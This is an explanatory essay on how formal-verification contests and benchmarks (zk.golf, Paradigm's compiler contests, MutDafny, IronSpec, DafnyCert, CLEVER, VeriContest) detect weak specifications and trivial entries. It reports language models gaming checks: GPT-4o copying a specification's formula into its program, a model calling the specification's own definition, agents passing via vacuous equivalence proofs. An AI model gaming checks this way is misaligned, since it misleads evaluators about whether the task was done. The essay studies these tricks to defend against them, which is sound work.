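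*zk.golf* (Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen, 2026) describes a competition in which the organisers write an interface for each challenge. The interface specifies the types of the inputs and outputs, the assumptions about the inputs (the precondition), and the guarantee about the outputs (the postcondition). Entrants may submit any circuit, provided they also submit a Lean proof that it satisfies the interface. They must also prove the circuit's cost, which is the number of equations plus the number of values the circuit allocates, and the entry with the lowest cost wins.

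The proof of correctness has two halves. Let P and Q be the precondition and postcondition, as before, and write C(x, y) for "the circuit accepts output y for input x". In simplified form, they are:

- Soundness: for all x and y, if P(x) and C(x, y) hold, then Q(x, y) holds.
- Completeness: for every x, if P(x) holds, then C(x, y) holds for some y.

Soundness means that the circuit accepts only correct outputs, and completeness means that it accepts at least one output for every permitted input. Here both words describe the entrant's circuit, not the organisers' specification, although many papers on specifications use them to describe the specification.

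Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen expect that if zk.golf required only soundness, the winning entry would be a circuit with a single equation, 1 = 0. No values satisfy that equation, so the circuit would accept nothing and be useless. The soundness formula would still hold for every specification, because C(x, y) would always be false and the circuit could never accept a wrong answer.

Requiring a proof of completeness excludes the trivial circuit 1 = 0. In a sorting challenge, the entrant would have to prove that the circuit accepts some output for [3, 1, 3], and 1 = 0 accepts none. Completeness also excludes less obvious versions of the trick, such as a circuit that checks whether the input is already in order and then returns it unchanged. This circuit is sound and takes less computation than sorting, but it accepts no output for [3, 1, 3].

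Soundness is just as necessary as completeness, because a circuit with no equations would be complete. It would accept every output for every input, including [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 3]. If the specification allows only one output per input, a sound and complete circuit must accept that output and no other.

Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen tried the approach on SHA-256, a standard function for computing a digital fingerprint of a file. They wrote the specification for its main step by hand, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced a circuit and both proofs in a couple of nights with light guidance. When they asked language models to make the circuit more efficient, the models sometimes tried changes that would have made it accept wrong answers, failed to prove the changed circuit correct, and backtracked. The proof requirement worked as intended in these cases, but the organisers were describing their own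 tool and gave no count of attempts or failures.

The quality of the contest still depends on the interface. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen argue that people can review a specification much more easily than a circuit, because its author doesn't have to make it efficient. For instance, a few lines of ordinary integer arithmetic can specify how to check an RSA signature, while an efficient circuit for it is extremely complicated. Their argument is good for cryptographic functions, which usually have one correct output and a published definition, but less convincing for a task whose requirements are unclear.

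Unlike the Farm-area task, zk.golf also doesn't need to hide the answer. Everyone can know how to compute the function, because the hard part is finding an efficient circuit for it.

Ranking by cost makes mistakes in the interface more dangerous. If the organisers of a sorting challenge forgot to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, a circuit that always outputs zeros would be sound and complete and have a very low cost. In a pass-or-fail benchmark it would earn the same score as a circuit that really sorts, but in a ranking by cost it would win. However, an implausibly low cost at the top of a public leaderboard is hard to miss, and a pass-or-fail benchmark gives no such warning.

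### What comparator checks

zk.golf relies on a tool called comparator to check the Lean proofs. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, originally built it for AIMO, a series of AI mathematics competitions. Reservoir's *Comparator* explains how it works. The organisers write a "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The entrant writes a "solution" file with the same theorem and a complete proof. Comparator then

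1. builds both files in a sandbox, so that the entrant's code can't tamper with the organisers' files;
2. checks that the theorem is the same in both, including every definition that its statement uses;
3. checks that the proof depends only on the axioms that the organisers permit;
4. runs the result through Lean's kernel, and through a second, separate kernel if the organisers want one.

The second step stops an entrant from redefining a term such as "greatest element". The third stops "sorry" and any axiom the entrant has added. Comparator checks the finished theorem and everything it depends on, so it doesn't need a list of forbidden constructs. The guarantee holds only if the sandbox works and the organisers haven't already compiled the entrant's file somewhere it could alter their own files.

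In lean-eval, Lean's own public benchmark of formal mathematics, comparator alone determines whether a solution counts. People review new problems before adding them to the benchmark. This division of work is sensible because one review of a statement serves every later entry.

Comparator gives less protection against trivial entries when the entrant has to supply a definition as well as a proof. In an example on Reservoir, the organisers want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, is true. They ask for a statement called "answer" and a proof that the hypothesis is true if and only if "answer" is true. They expect "true" or "false", but the entrant defines "answer" as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is then trivial, and comparator accepts it. The documentation therefore requires a person or another program to check every such entry.

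A contest in which entrants write their own specifications has this problem. Suppose the organisers ask for a definition of "correctly sorted", a program, and a proof that its output is always correctly sorted. An entrant can define "correctly sorted" as "true" and submit any program that terminates. Comparator would confirm that the definition has the right name and type and that the proof is valid, but it could not detect that the definition is trivial.

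Entrants in zk.golf also supply a definition, the circuit, but the soundness and completeness theorems tie it to an interface that the organisers control. zkSecurity describes Clean, the Lean framework behind the contest, as requiring soundness only for inputs that meet the circuit's assumptions, and P(x) is also a premise of the completeness formula above. The assumptions are therefore the weak point, because if no input met them, both formulas would hold for every circuit, including 1 = 0. According to an unconfirmed second-hand report, a competitor called QED Audit took over the leaderboard through a similar loophole, in which a false premise made the required statement hold automatically.

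Before they publish an interface, organisers can prove that at least one input meets the assumptions. This proof guards against the case where no input does, but it would not reveal assumptions that exclude only the difficult inputs.

### Rewarding people who find the errors

The investment firm Paradigm runs a contest much like zk.golf, but for a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. In *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler*, entrants modify a compiler for Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, to reduce the fees for deploying and running the compiled programs. They can't change the Lean theorem stating that the compiler is correct. Paradigm's *Submit a record* requires that the modified compiler build, that its proof use no unapproved axioms and that Lean still accept the fixed specification. Paradigm then measures the fees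 on a private set of programs.

Paradigm presents the theorem as a replacement for any review of whether an entry broke something, but whether it can replace that review depends on what it covers. Correctness theorems for compilers often apply only to programs that the compiler successfully translates, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy them, just as a circuit that accepts nothing is sound. If Paradigm's theorem has this form, the private programs have to rule out such a compiler, as completeness rules out such a circuit in zk.golf. They can do so because a program that the compiler rejects can't be deployed.

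In a second Paradigm contest, entrants look for errors in the specification itself. The specification, described in Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge*, is a formal description of Solidity in Lean that predicts what a program will return, record and store. Entrants try to find a program that behaves differently from the prediction when the real compiler translates it and an Ethereum machine runs it. Someone who notices an error in the specification can then score by reporting it, and no longer has to choose between exploiting it and keeping quiet.

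The contest can settle each claim by running the program, because Solidity already has a working compiler to compare against. A new task may have no such trusted program, so an entrant who reports an error would have to persuade the organisers that the specification is wrong. Even so, organisers could offer points for any entry that meets their specification but plainly fails the task. For the sorting task with the missing clause, an entrant could earn these points by submitting the program that returns zeros and labelling it a bug report.

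## Can mutation testing show that a specification is too weak?

A sorting specification that accepts a program returning only zeros is too weak, but somebody has to think of that program to find the problem. Mutation testing automates the search for such programs. A tool makes many copies of a working program, each with one small change, and runs the verifier on each copy against the same specification. If the verifier accepts a copy that behaves differently from the original, the specification allows at least two behaviours, so it is too weak for a task with only one right answer. But a specification that rejects every changed copy can still require the wrong thing, because the copies are judged against the original program's behaviour, which may itself be wrong.

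### The procedure

Programmers developed mutation testing to judge test suites. They plant small errors in a program and count how many the tests catch. To judge a specification, a tool uses the verifier in place of the tests:

1. Start with a program that the verifier accepts.
2. Make a mutant by changing one thing, such as replacing < with ≤, deleting a statement or using a different variable.
3. Run the verifier on the mutant, with the specification unchanged.
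4. Repeat for every change the tool knows how to make.

The mutation score is the number of mutants the verifier rejected, divided by the number it either accepted or rejected. It excludes mutants that don't compile and those on which the verifier ran out of time.

Researchers who examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar did something like this by hand. IronFleet's program carries out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require that. Silva and colleagues recount that the researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification.

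Suppose the original program for the sorting task builds its output by inserting each input item in turn before the first larger item already in the output, or at the end if there is none. The table shows four mutants of this program, assuming the verifier finds a proof whenever one exists.

| Change to the program | Output for [3, 1, 3] | Ordered | Ordered, same length | Ordered, a rearrangement of the input |
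|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the step that inserts the item | [] | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Replace the whole program with one that returns zeros | [0, 0, 0] | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Insert in front of the first smaller item | [3, 3, 1] | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Insert in front of the first larger or equal item | [1, 3, 3] | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Mutation score | | 25% | 50% | 75% |

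The score rises as the specification improves, and each weak specification accepts a mutant that shows what the specification is missing. But the adequate specification scores only 75%, and adding to it could not raise that score.

### Equivalent mutants and missing proofs

The last mutant in the table puts a new 3 in front of an existing 3 instead of behind it. The two 3s are identical, so the mutant returns the same list as the original for every input. It is an equivalent mutant, so it meets every postcondition that the original meets.

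Equivalent mutants lower the scores of good and bad specifications alike. They can't all be removed automatically, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether the two always behave the same way. Tools can recognise some of them. When Certora released *Gambit*, a mutant generator for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), better detection of equivalent mutants was still a planned feature.

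Missing proofs distort the score in the other direction. A verifier rejects a program whenever it fails to find a proof, even if the program is correct. Suppose a mutant of the sorting program inserts 0 where it should insert the item. It returns a list of zeros, which is ordered and has the right length, so it meets both of the weak specifications. But Dafny needs a loop invariant to prove that. The original program includes the invariant "the output so far is ordered", and the mutant also needs "every item so far is 0". Without the second invariant, Dafny can't rule out that the mutant will insert a 0 between a 1 and a 5. It therefore rejects the mutant, and the weak specification gets credit for catching it.

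In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) point out a related problem with loops. Some changes to a loop stop Dafny from proving that the loop ends. Dafny then rejects the mutant whatever the postcondition is, so even a postcondition of "true" would get credit.

An entrant who writes both the program and the specification could raise the mutation score without strengthening the postcondition. They could leave the postcondition at "ordered" and add loop invariants that describe exactly what the program does on each pass. Almost any change to the loop would then break an invariant, but the postcondition would still accept the empty list as output. Organisers can guard against this by including mutants that replace the whole program body with loop-free code, which needs no invariants.

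### What the survivors turn out to be

Amaral and colleagues' tool, also called MutDafny, has given the best picture so far of how mutation testing works on real specifications. It makes 40 kinds of change, 30 of which come from mutation tools for other languages. For the other 10, the researchers read 1,475 changes to Dafny projects whose descriptions suggested bug fixes, and reversed some of the fixes to get realistic mistakes.

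They ran the tool on 794 Dafny programs and got 118,458 mutants. Dafny rejected 76,517 of them and accepted 30,459, and the rest either didn't compile or took too long. The programs' average score was 82%, and half of them scored between 76% and 96%. Pooling all the mutants instead of counting every program equally gives about 72%, so programs with many mutants tended to score lower.

Most of the survivors say little about any particular postcondition, because 19,424 of them were in code that had none. Authors often leave one out on purpose, for example on a helper function. That left 11,035 survivors in methods with postconditions, too many to read, so the researchers picked 24 files at random and one person spent eight hours on the 284 survivors in them:

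- 157 were equivalent to the original program.
- 77 exposed a weak specification.
- 50 remained undecided.

Only about a quarter of the survivors were useful, and those 77 pointed to five weak specifications. Reading all 11,035 at the same pace would take more than 300 hours.

A trivial entry could exploit each of the five faults. Three of the tasks ask for the items that two arrays share, or for those that appear in only the first. Their postconditions require every item in the result to belong there but allow the result to omit items that belong, so an empty list passes. A fourth task asks for the sum of the common divisors of two numbers, but its postcondition compares the sum with each divisor separately, so a program can leave some divisors out. The fifth task is to insert a value into a search tree. Its postcondition requires a valid tree but doesn't require the tree to contain the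 new value, so a program that does nothing passes.

For one of the specifications that accept the empty list, only two surviving mutants revealed the fault. The programs had 149 mutants each on average, so two survivors would hardly affect the score. Organisers who use mutation testing should therefore investigate the survivors rather than rely on a score threshold.

Contests that grade specifications directly can avoid much of this work by choosing the mutants themselves. Certora (2025) describes two contests in which participants wrote specifications for smart contracts. The company prepared a set of mutants using its knowledge of the field, and a specification earned more of the reward by catching more of them. An earlier contest, in Code4rena's *Blockswap Formal Verification Contest with Certora* (2023), also made each planted bug worth less when more entrants caught it. A bug that starts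 at X points is worth

X × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

if n entrants catch it, so a bug worth 100 points to a single finder is worth about 39 when ten people find it. (The stated purpose was to discourage people from entering under several names.) A person who plants a bug deliberately is unlikely to produce an equivalent mutant. And because these contests fix the program, an entrant can't pick a program that suits a weak specification.

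### Changing the specification instead of the program

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reverses the procedure by changing the specification instead of the program. Suppose a specification requires the output to be ordered and no longer than the input. The tool might change "no longer than" to "exactly as long as". A correct sorting program also meets this stricter version, so the original specification required less than the program delivers. A person then has to decide whether the difference matters. Here it does, because the original accepts an empty list as the output for any input.

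The tool discards any changed specification that is equivalent to or weaker than the original, because a program that meets the original also meets those. It also discards vacuous ones. For the rest, it runs the full proof again and reports the strictest versions that the program still meets. Specifications are shorter than programs, so there are fewer changes to try. A verifier can also often determine automatically whether one specification is weaker than another, while no comparable filter exists for mutants of a program.

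However, a small change to an existing clause is unlikely to produce a clause that the author forgot. In a sorting specification, for example, no single change to "ordered" gives "a rearrangement of the input". In one test, Goldweber and colleagues paired a faulty sorting specification with a correct program, and none of the 50 changed specifications gave a hint of the fault. They attribute this to extra loop invariants in the program, which made the proofs fail.

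IronSpec also includes two simpler tools. One is a sanity checker of about 300 lines, which checks which inputs and outputs the postconditions mention, without running the verifier. It raises its most serious warning if no postcondition depends on the input, as with "ordered", or if none constrains the output. It would probably give no warning for "ordered, same length", because that specification mentions the input. The other tool is a method for writing small proofs about particular cases. For example, a tester tries to prove that a sorting specification rejects [42, 500] as the output for [42, 1, 500]. If the proof fails, the tester tries to prove that the specification accepts this output, and a successful proof is definite evidence of a fault.

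With all three methods, the researchers found ten specification bugs in six real verified systems, and the systems' developers confirmed all ten. Mutation gave the initial hint for only two of the bugs, the sanity checker for five, and the small proofs for three.

- Two of the sanity checker's finds were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. The specifications of its encrypt and decrypt functions were weak enough to accept a program that returns a single zero byte whatever the input is.
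- The small proofs found three bugs in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on a shared record even if some of them cheat. Two made the model of a cheating computer too weak and one made it too strong, and together they had allowed the overall proof to succeed.
- One of the bugs that mutation revealed was in the file system DaisyNFS, whose specification accepted a program that always returns an error. Its developers already knew about this.

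Across all 14 specifications in the study, 61 changed versions survived, and the researchers judged 13 of them to be false alarms. This false-alarm rate isn't comparable to MutDafny's much higher one, because eight of the 14 specifications were small examples with known faults.

### Certificates in place of a score

A surviving mutant becomes real evidence once somebody shows that it behaves differently from the original. DafnyCert, the tool by Silva and colleagues, looks for that evidence automatically, and also tries to prove the opposite, that the specification allows only one output for each input. It works in this order:

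1. It writes a *harness*, a short piece of Dafny code that calls the program twice on the same input and claims that the two results are equal. If Dafny proves the claim, the harness is a *certificate of strength*.
2. If Dafny can't prove it, the tool generates up to 200 inputs that meet the precondition and records what the original program returns for each.
3. It makes mutants of the program and keeps those that Dafny accepts against the unchanged specification.
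4. It runs these mutants on the same inputs. If a mutant returns something different from the original on any of them, the mutant and that input together form a *certificate of weakness*.
5. If it finds neither certificate, it falls back on the mutation score.

The harness may look pointless, since a program that involves no chance will obviously return the same result twice. But when Dafny checks a call to a program, it doesn't look at the code inside. It knows only that the result meets the postcondition. The two results could therefore be any two outputs that the postcondition accepts, and Dafny has to prove this:

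for all x, y₁ and y₂, if P(x), Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) hold, then y₁ = y₂.

The formula is false for "ordered", because [] and [1, 3, 3] are both acceptable outputs for [3, 1, 3]. It is true for "ordered, a rearrangement of the input", but Dafny might still fail to prove it without help, because the natural argument is an induction: the smallest item comes first in both lists, and the same is true of what remains. This difficulty is common. Dafny failed to prove the harness for 72 specifications that are single-output, and 59 of the completed proofs needed an extra lemma that calls itself, which is how induction is written in Dafny.

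A certificate of weakness avoids both problems with the mutation score. The mutant can't be equivalent, because it gives a different result on some input. And a missing proof can't produce a false certificate, because Dafny has to accept the mutant.

For example, the program AddMinimumRungs, from the benchmark VeriEquivBench, receives the heights of the rungs on a ladder and the longest step a climber can take. It must return the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top. Its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative, but VeriEquivBench labels the specification "strong". DafnyCert replaced the whole program with a mutant that returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0.

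Trivial programs like this one expose most of the weak specifications. On a sample of 491 programs, the tool found certificates of weakness for 404 using every kind of change it supports. Replacing the body with default values, such as 0 or an empty list, was enough for 73% of those 404, though these replacements made up only 0.6% of the mutants. Organisers who can run only one check should probably choose this one.

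A separate validator checks every certificate. It rebuilds the file from the original benchmark, confirms that nothing has changed outside the parts that a certificate may fill in, rejects unproved assumptions, and then runs Dafny. The check is the same whoever produced the certificate, so in a contest a rival or a language model could challenge a specification, and the organisers could check the challenge by machine. They would still have to decide whether the task was supposed to have a single answer.

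### Testing for an impossible precondition

A vacuous specification is easy to notice in ordinary mutation testing, because the verifier accepts practically every mutant and the score is close to zero. The harness would instead rate the specification for lists "longer than 10 items and shorter than 5" as strong, because anything follows from a contradictory precondition, including that the two results are equal.

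To prevent this, the validator adds the line "assert false" to the end of the harness and runs Dafny again. Dafny can prove that assertion only if the assumptions contradict each other, so the validator rejects the certificate if the proof succeeds. For the impossible list lengths, Dafny should find the contradiction immediately.

If the proof fails, though, either the precondition is satisfiable or it is contradictory and Dafny failed to prove the contradiction. For example, a program might take three positive whole numbers a, b and c, with the precondition a³ + b³ = c³. No such numbers exist, but that is a case of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Dafny won't prove it unaided. Silva and colleagues therefore have to assume that the specifications with certificates of strength have satisfiable preconditions.

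A more reliable check is to find one input and run the precondition on it to confirm that it holds. Every certificate of weakness already contains such an input. DafnyCert's input generator also found at least one for 96.4% of all the programs in the study, so organisers could check most specifications this way with little effort. The rest would need a person or a better generator, because failing to find an input doesn't prove that none exists.

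Definitions that are harmless separately can also contradict each other when combined, so when IronSpec checks a changed part of a specification for vacuity, it also checks the definitions that use that part. Goldweber and colleagues also mention a case from January 2022, when Notional Finance discovered a flaw in a verified smart contract that would have let someone spend the same money twice. The proof had succeeded despite the flaw because part of the specification was vacuous, which people who inspected the specification had missed.

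### How the certificates compare with labels and scores

Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 3,910 Dafny programs from two benchmarks. It produced certificates for 3,570 (91.3%) without help. The researchers completed four of the remaining 340 by hand and gave the other 336 to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5. The validator accepted a certificate for every one, at a total cost of about $90.

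Of the specifications, 587 had certificates of strength and 3,323 had certificates of weakness. Most of the programs came from VeriEquivBench, for which a language model was asked to write a strong specification and a weak one for each problem, so these counts don't show that 85% of specifications are accidentally too weak.

The certificates contradicted 16.3% of the benchmarks' own labels. Some of these contradictions are artefacts, because VeriEquivBench labels whole files, and a file can contain several programs with different specifications. But in files with only one program, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2%) accept more than one output. The label seems to record which step of the process produced a specification, not how good it is. Silva and colleagues looked at ten specifications labelled weak that accept only one output, and for five of them the "strong" version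 of the same task had no postcondition.

Human annotators did better, but they also made mistakes. They had labelled 218 specifications in the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, and the certificates contradicted 20 of those labels. In 19 of the 20 cases, the annotators had labelled a specification as strong when it allowed several outputs.

The certificates can also be used to check the mutation score itself. DafnyCert computed a score for 324 of the programs it couldn't certify automatically, and rated a specification strong only if Dafny rejected every mutant. These ratings barely correlated with the final certificates (0.0968, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

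Both kinds of error contributed. Of the 72 specifications in this group that really are single-output, 61 scored below 100% because of equivalent mutants. Of the 32 specifications with perfect scores, only 11 are single-output. The other 21 accept several outputs but scored 100% because none of the mutants happened to pass.

These 324 programs are the difficult ones left over after the certificates dealt with the rest, so the score would probably do better on an ordinary collection of programs. Lowering the threshold to 83% would also have raised the correlation to 0.6955, but Silva and colleagues found that threshold by looking at the answers, which organisers judging a new set of entries won't have.

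### Restating the program as its own specification

An entry in the sorting task can pass every automatic check in DafnyCert without sorting anything. Suppose the program returns the empty list and the postcondition is "the output is the empty list". The proof is trivial. Any mutant that returns something else fails, so the mutation score is as high as it can be. The specification is also single-output, so it gets a certificate of strength, and the "assert false" check detects no problem because every list meets the precondition.

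These checks measure how tightly a specification constrains the output, and the easiest way to constrain it tightly is to describe what the program already does. An entrant can do this for any program by translating its code into a formula and using that as the postcondition. An entrant can also do it by accident, for example by copying into the specification a bug that makes a sorting routine drop repeated values. Any mutant that keeps the repeated values will then fail the specification. Silva and colleagues found one specification in Dafny-Synthesis that allows exactly one output per input, but not the output that the task describes. The human annotator had labelled it weak, and was right that it didn't capture the task.

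An entrant can also restrict the inputs. With the precondition "the list has at most one item", the postcondition "the output equals the input" is satisfiable, allows only one output for each input, and is correct for the lists it covers.

There seems to be no published case of an entrant deliberately restating a program to raise a mutation score. The nearest evidence is in Maji's *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), where one language model wrote Dafny specifications of the eligibility rules for clinical trials and another wrote the programs. At first, both models worked from the same list of facts extracted from each trial's documents. The programs verified at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the verifier rejected every mutant. Maji does not count this as evidence that the method works, because the models had no chance to disagree. Any error in the shared list would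 have appeared in both the specification and the program.

Maji then had each model read the original text separately. Even with the same model in both roles, the program met the specification for only 59.3% of the documents that could be compared. In one case with a weaker model, the program passed by calling the specification's own definition, much like the entry for Farm-area.

Organisers who have a program they trust can mutate that program instead of the entrant's. The entrant's specification then has to accept the trusted program and reject its mutants. "The output is the empty list" fails immediately, because the trusted sorting program doesn't meet it. But somebody has to prove that the trusted program meets each new specification, and when Dafny can't find that proof, the specification may be wrong or the proof may only need another hint.

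## Can an entry be checked against a hidden reference specification?

In a sorting task, an entry can pass a mutation test if its program returns the empty list and its specification requires the empty list. It fails when its specification is compared with an independent definition of sorting. Organisers can write that definition themselves, as a reference specification, and hide it until entrants have committed to their own specifications. They can then require a proof that the two specifications agree or that the entrant's program meets the reference. Either proof is good evidence for the entry if the reference is right. A missing proof is much weaker evidence against it, because the reference may be wrong or may formalise a different but reasonable reading of the task.

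### Comparing two specifications

Write Pe and Qe for the entry's precondition and postcondition, and Pr and Qr for the reference's. The entry is at least as demanding as the reference if, for every input x and output y:

- if Pr(x) holds, then Pe(x) holds;
- if Pr(x) and Qe(x, y) hold, then Qr(x, y) holds.

The first condition means the entry covers every input the reference covers. The second means that, on those inputs, the entry accepts no output that the reference rejects. Together they guarantee that any program M that meets the entry's specification also meets the reference. If Pr(x) holds, then Pe(x) holds, so Qe(x, M(x)) holds, and therefore Qr(x, M(x)) holds.

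The specifications are equivalent if the converse also holds: Pe(x) implies Pr(x), and Pe(x) together with Qr(x, y) implies Qe(x, y).

Suppose the reference for the sorting task is "ordered, and every value occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input", for all lists. Here is how five entries compare with it:

| Entry | Covers every list? | Accepts only correct outputs? | Does the converse hold? |
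|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Yes | No, it accepts [] for [3, 1, 3] | Yes |
| The output is the empty list | Yes | No, it accepts [] for [3, 1, 3] | No, it rejects [1, 3, 3] |
| Ordered, a rearrangement, for lists without repeated values | No, it excludes [3, 1, 3] | Yes | Yes |
| Strictly increasing, a rearrangement | Yes | Yes | No, it rejects [1, 3, 3] |
| Ordered, and input and output positions can be paired one to one so that paired positions hold equal values | Yes | Yes | Yes |

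The strictly increasing entry is at least as demanding as the reference, but only because it accepts no output for [3, 1, 3]. Organisers who test only whether an entry is at least as demanding as the reference therefore also need a proof that some program meets the entry.

The last entry correctly describes sorting, but in different words from the reference. Proving that it implies the reference is easy, because the pairing matches every 3 in the input with a 3 in the output, so both contain the same number of 3s. The converse is harder, because the prover has to construct a pairing from the counts. It could match the first 3 with the first 3 and the second with the second, then show by induction that this uses every position exactly once. Unless the verifier's library already contains that theorem, an automatic solver may well fail to find the proof, and organisers who treat the failure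 as a wrong answer would reject a correct entry.

### Proving the program against the reference

If organisers care only about the program, they can skip comparing specifications and ask for a proof that the program meets the reference specification. This is fairer to an entrant who writes a correct sorting program but specifies only that the output is ordered. Organisers need to compare specifications if the contest is meant to test whether entrants can write them.

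In both cases, whoever writes the proof must see the reference. If entrants see it before they write the program, it becomes an ordinary supplied specification, and they may be able to copy the answer from it, as in the Farm-area task. Organisers can avoid this by revealing the reference only after they lock the entrant's work, or by searching for the proof themselves.

### CLEVER

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses both checks. It provides handwritten Lean specifications for 161 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. For each problem, a model reads the plain-language description and writes its own specification. It then receives the hidden reference and must prove the two equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that it meets the reference. A problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts both proofs.

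The equivalence theorem has this form:

for every program f, f meets the entrant's specification on every input if and only if f meets the reference on every input.

For the task of adding two integers x and y, the reference requires that the result minus x minus y is 0. One model specified that the result equals x + y, and proved the two specifications equivalent by rearranging the equation in each direction.

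The theorem has a loophole. If no program can meet either specification, "if and only if" holds even if the two have nothing else in common. For example, if the sorting reference mistakenly required strictly increasing output, which is impossible for a list with duplicates, an entrant could match it with "the output has length −1". Sosso and colleagues found two proofs of this kind when they ran AI agents on CLEVER. They suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably meets each one.

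Thakur and colleagues also tried to keep the reference specifications from revealing the program. One problem asks whether a list is a palindrome whose sum is at most w. When the specification was a formula that Lean could evaluate, GPT-4o copied the formula into its program and the proof was trivial. The researchers replaced the formula with four implications, such as "if the result is true, the list is a palindrome". GPT-4o then had to write its own test, which compared the list with its reverse, and its proof failed.

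This makes copying harder but doesn't always hide the method. The reference for Fibonacci numbers includes a rule that adds the two previous values, so anyone who reads it learns the algorithm. A specification of the MD5 checksum has to describe the exact computation, and the researchers left that problem out after finding no suitable Lean library.

In 2025, with ten minutes per problem, no system solved more than one of the 161 problems, and that one was the addition problem. The best results were 3 problems for equivalence and 14 for programs.

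Agents did far better a year later. Sosso and colleagues gave them up to an hour per proof attempt, or four hours for a slower open-weight model. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, matched 67 references when any successful attempt counted, and solved 59 problems under CLEVER's own rules. Codex with GPT-5.4 was close behind. Claude's median proof attempt cost $1.17. When the two agents were shown the reference and tested only on the program half, they succeeded on 104 and 105 problems. In *WybeCoder*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar success rate, 62.1%, on a translated and partly repaired version of CLEVER that tested only programs and proofs.

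### Why good specifications failed to match

Missing proofs don't account for most of the difference between 67 matched specifications and about 105 proved programs. In its first run, Claude matched 59 references. It argued that the reference was wrong for 66 problems and that both specifications were defensible for 22. It found a fault in its own specification for 9 and in both specifications for 1. Only 4 attempts ran out of time.

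A failed equivalence proof doesn't show that two specifications differ. To show a difference, organisers can also ask for an input and an output that one specification accepts and the other rejects. For "ordered", the input [3, 1, 3] and the output [] are enough. If nobody proves either equivalence or a difference, the comparison is undecided, and the entrant shouldn't lose points for it. Undecided cases may be common with a weaker prover. According to Sosso and colleagues, the model-based prover that Verina uses for this comparison rarely settles it, so Verina falls back on tests.

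Mistakes in the references did more damage. Sosso and colleagues reported 80 faulty references to CLEVER's developers, who accepted all 80 reports and are correcting the references. In 21 references, the specification's author had misread the task description. Most of the other faults came from how the author had written the condition in Lean. The most common of these, in 15 references, was writing "and" instead of "if ... then". For example, if a sorting task covers only non-empty lists, the condition should be "if the list is non-empty, then the output is an ordered rearrangement". If the author instead writes "the list is non-empty and the output is an ordered rearrangement", the condition is false for the empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can meet the specification.

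A faulty reference usually rejects correct specifications, but it can also accept wrong ones. In three of the agents' runs, the generated specification contained the same mistake as the reference, and the equivalence proof succeeded.

Each of CLEVER's references took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 for a colleague to review, yet 81 problems still had a faulty reference or helper definition. The benchmark included complete correctness proofs for only four problems. Proving a program against every reference would probably have caught only about half of the faults. When Claude tried this on the 81 faulty problems, it flagged 44 and proved programs for 34 of the others. Comparing specifications exposed far more faults, because a program can satisfy a specification that is wrong because it is too weak. Organisers should therefore investigate a claimed difference between an entry and the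 reference before deducting points, and rescore every entry if the reference is wrong.

An entry based on a valid reading of an ambiguous task can lose even when the reference is correct. Sosso and colleagues considered 80 references sound. Claude matched 65 of them and failed to produce a valid specification for 2. The other 13 had descriptions that allowed another reading, and Claude's specifications matched none of those references. One CLEVER problem, for example, is to check whether a date is in the format mm-dd-yyyy, but it is unclear whether a single-digit month is acceptable. The most frequent disagreements were about inputs at the edge of what the task covers. In a sorting task, such an input might be a list longer than the stated maximum.

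Sosso and colleagues tried two ways to reduce these mismatches. First, they gave the agents general guidance on writing specifications, plus examples and tests for each problem. More of Claude's specifications then counted as valid readings (157, up from 147), but fewer matched the reference (56, down from 59). The agents judged which readings were valid, and the researchers inspected Claude's judgements, so the counts of valid readings are less certain than the proofs. Then they asked Claude to write up to four readings of each of the 105 problems it hadn't matched with guidance. It produced 290 specifications, of which 15 matched, and the total for the sound references rose only from 61 to 65.

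They now recommend fixing the descriptions, for instance by using a language model to look for ambiguities, then resolving them before anyone competes. That seems more promising than asking entrants to guess, though nobody seems to have tested it on CLEVER.

Organisers could also drop the converse and accept any feasible entry that is at least as demanding as the reference. In Claude's first run, 15 of the 22 defensible mismatches were stricter than the reference and would have passed. This change would have helped GPT-5.4 much less, because 12 of its mismatches were weaker than the reference and only 4 were stricter.

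### Building a reference with a program and tests

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, used a more elaborate process to produce their reference specifications. They first wrote the specification, Rust program and Verus proof by hand for 91 competitive-programming problems. A coding agent used these as examples to extend the set to 1,006 problems (another version of the benchmark has 1,007). At least two experts reviewed each problem. If the agent couldn't finish a proof in 20 minutes, an expert helped or took over, and the researchers discarded the problem if another 20 minutes weren't enough.

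They checked each reference in three ways:

- They submitted the program to the website that published the problem, which ran it on its own hidden tests, and then proved in Verus that the accepted program meets the reference.
- Experts compared the reference with the plain-language description and looked for requirements that would force a particular algorithm.
- They generated wrong outputs, mostly by running faulty versions of the program, and checked that the postcondition rejects them. A tool called Post2Exe turned 85% of the postconditions into programs that could run this check automatically, and people reviewed the rest.

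The wrong outputs exposed 60 postconditions that were too weak, even though experts had already reviewed the specifications. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a value in an ordered list, or −1 for both if the value is absent. Its postcondition accepted [−9, −8], because it didn't require each position to be either −1 or non-negative. The researchers had the agent revise all 60.

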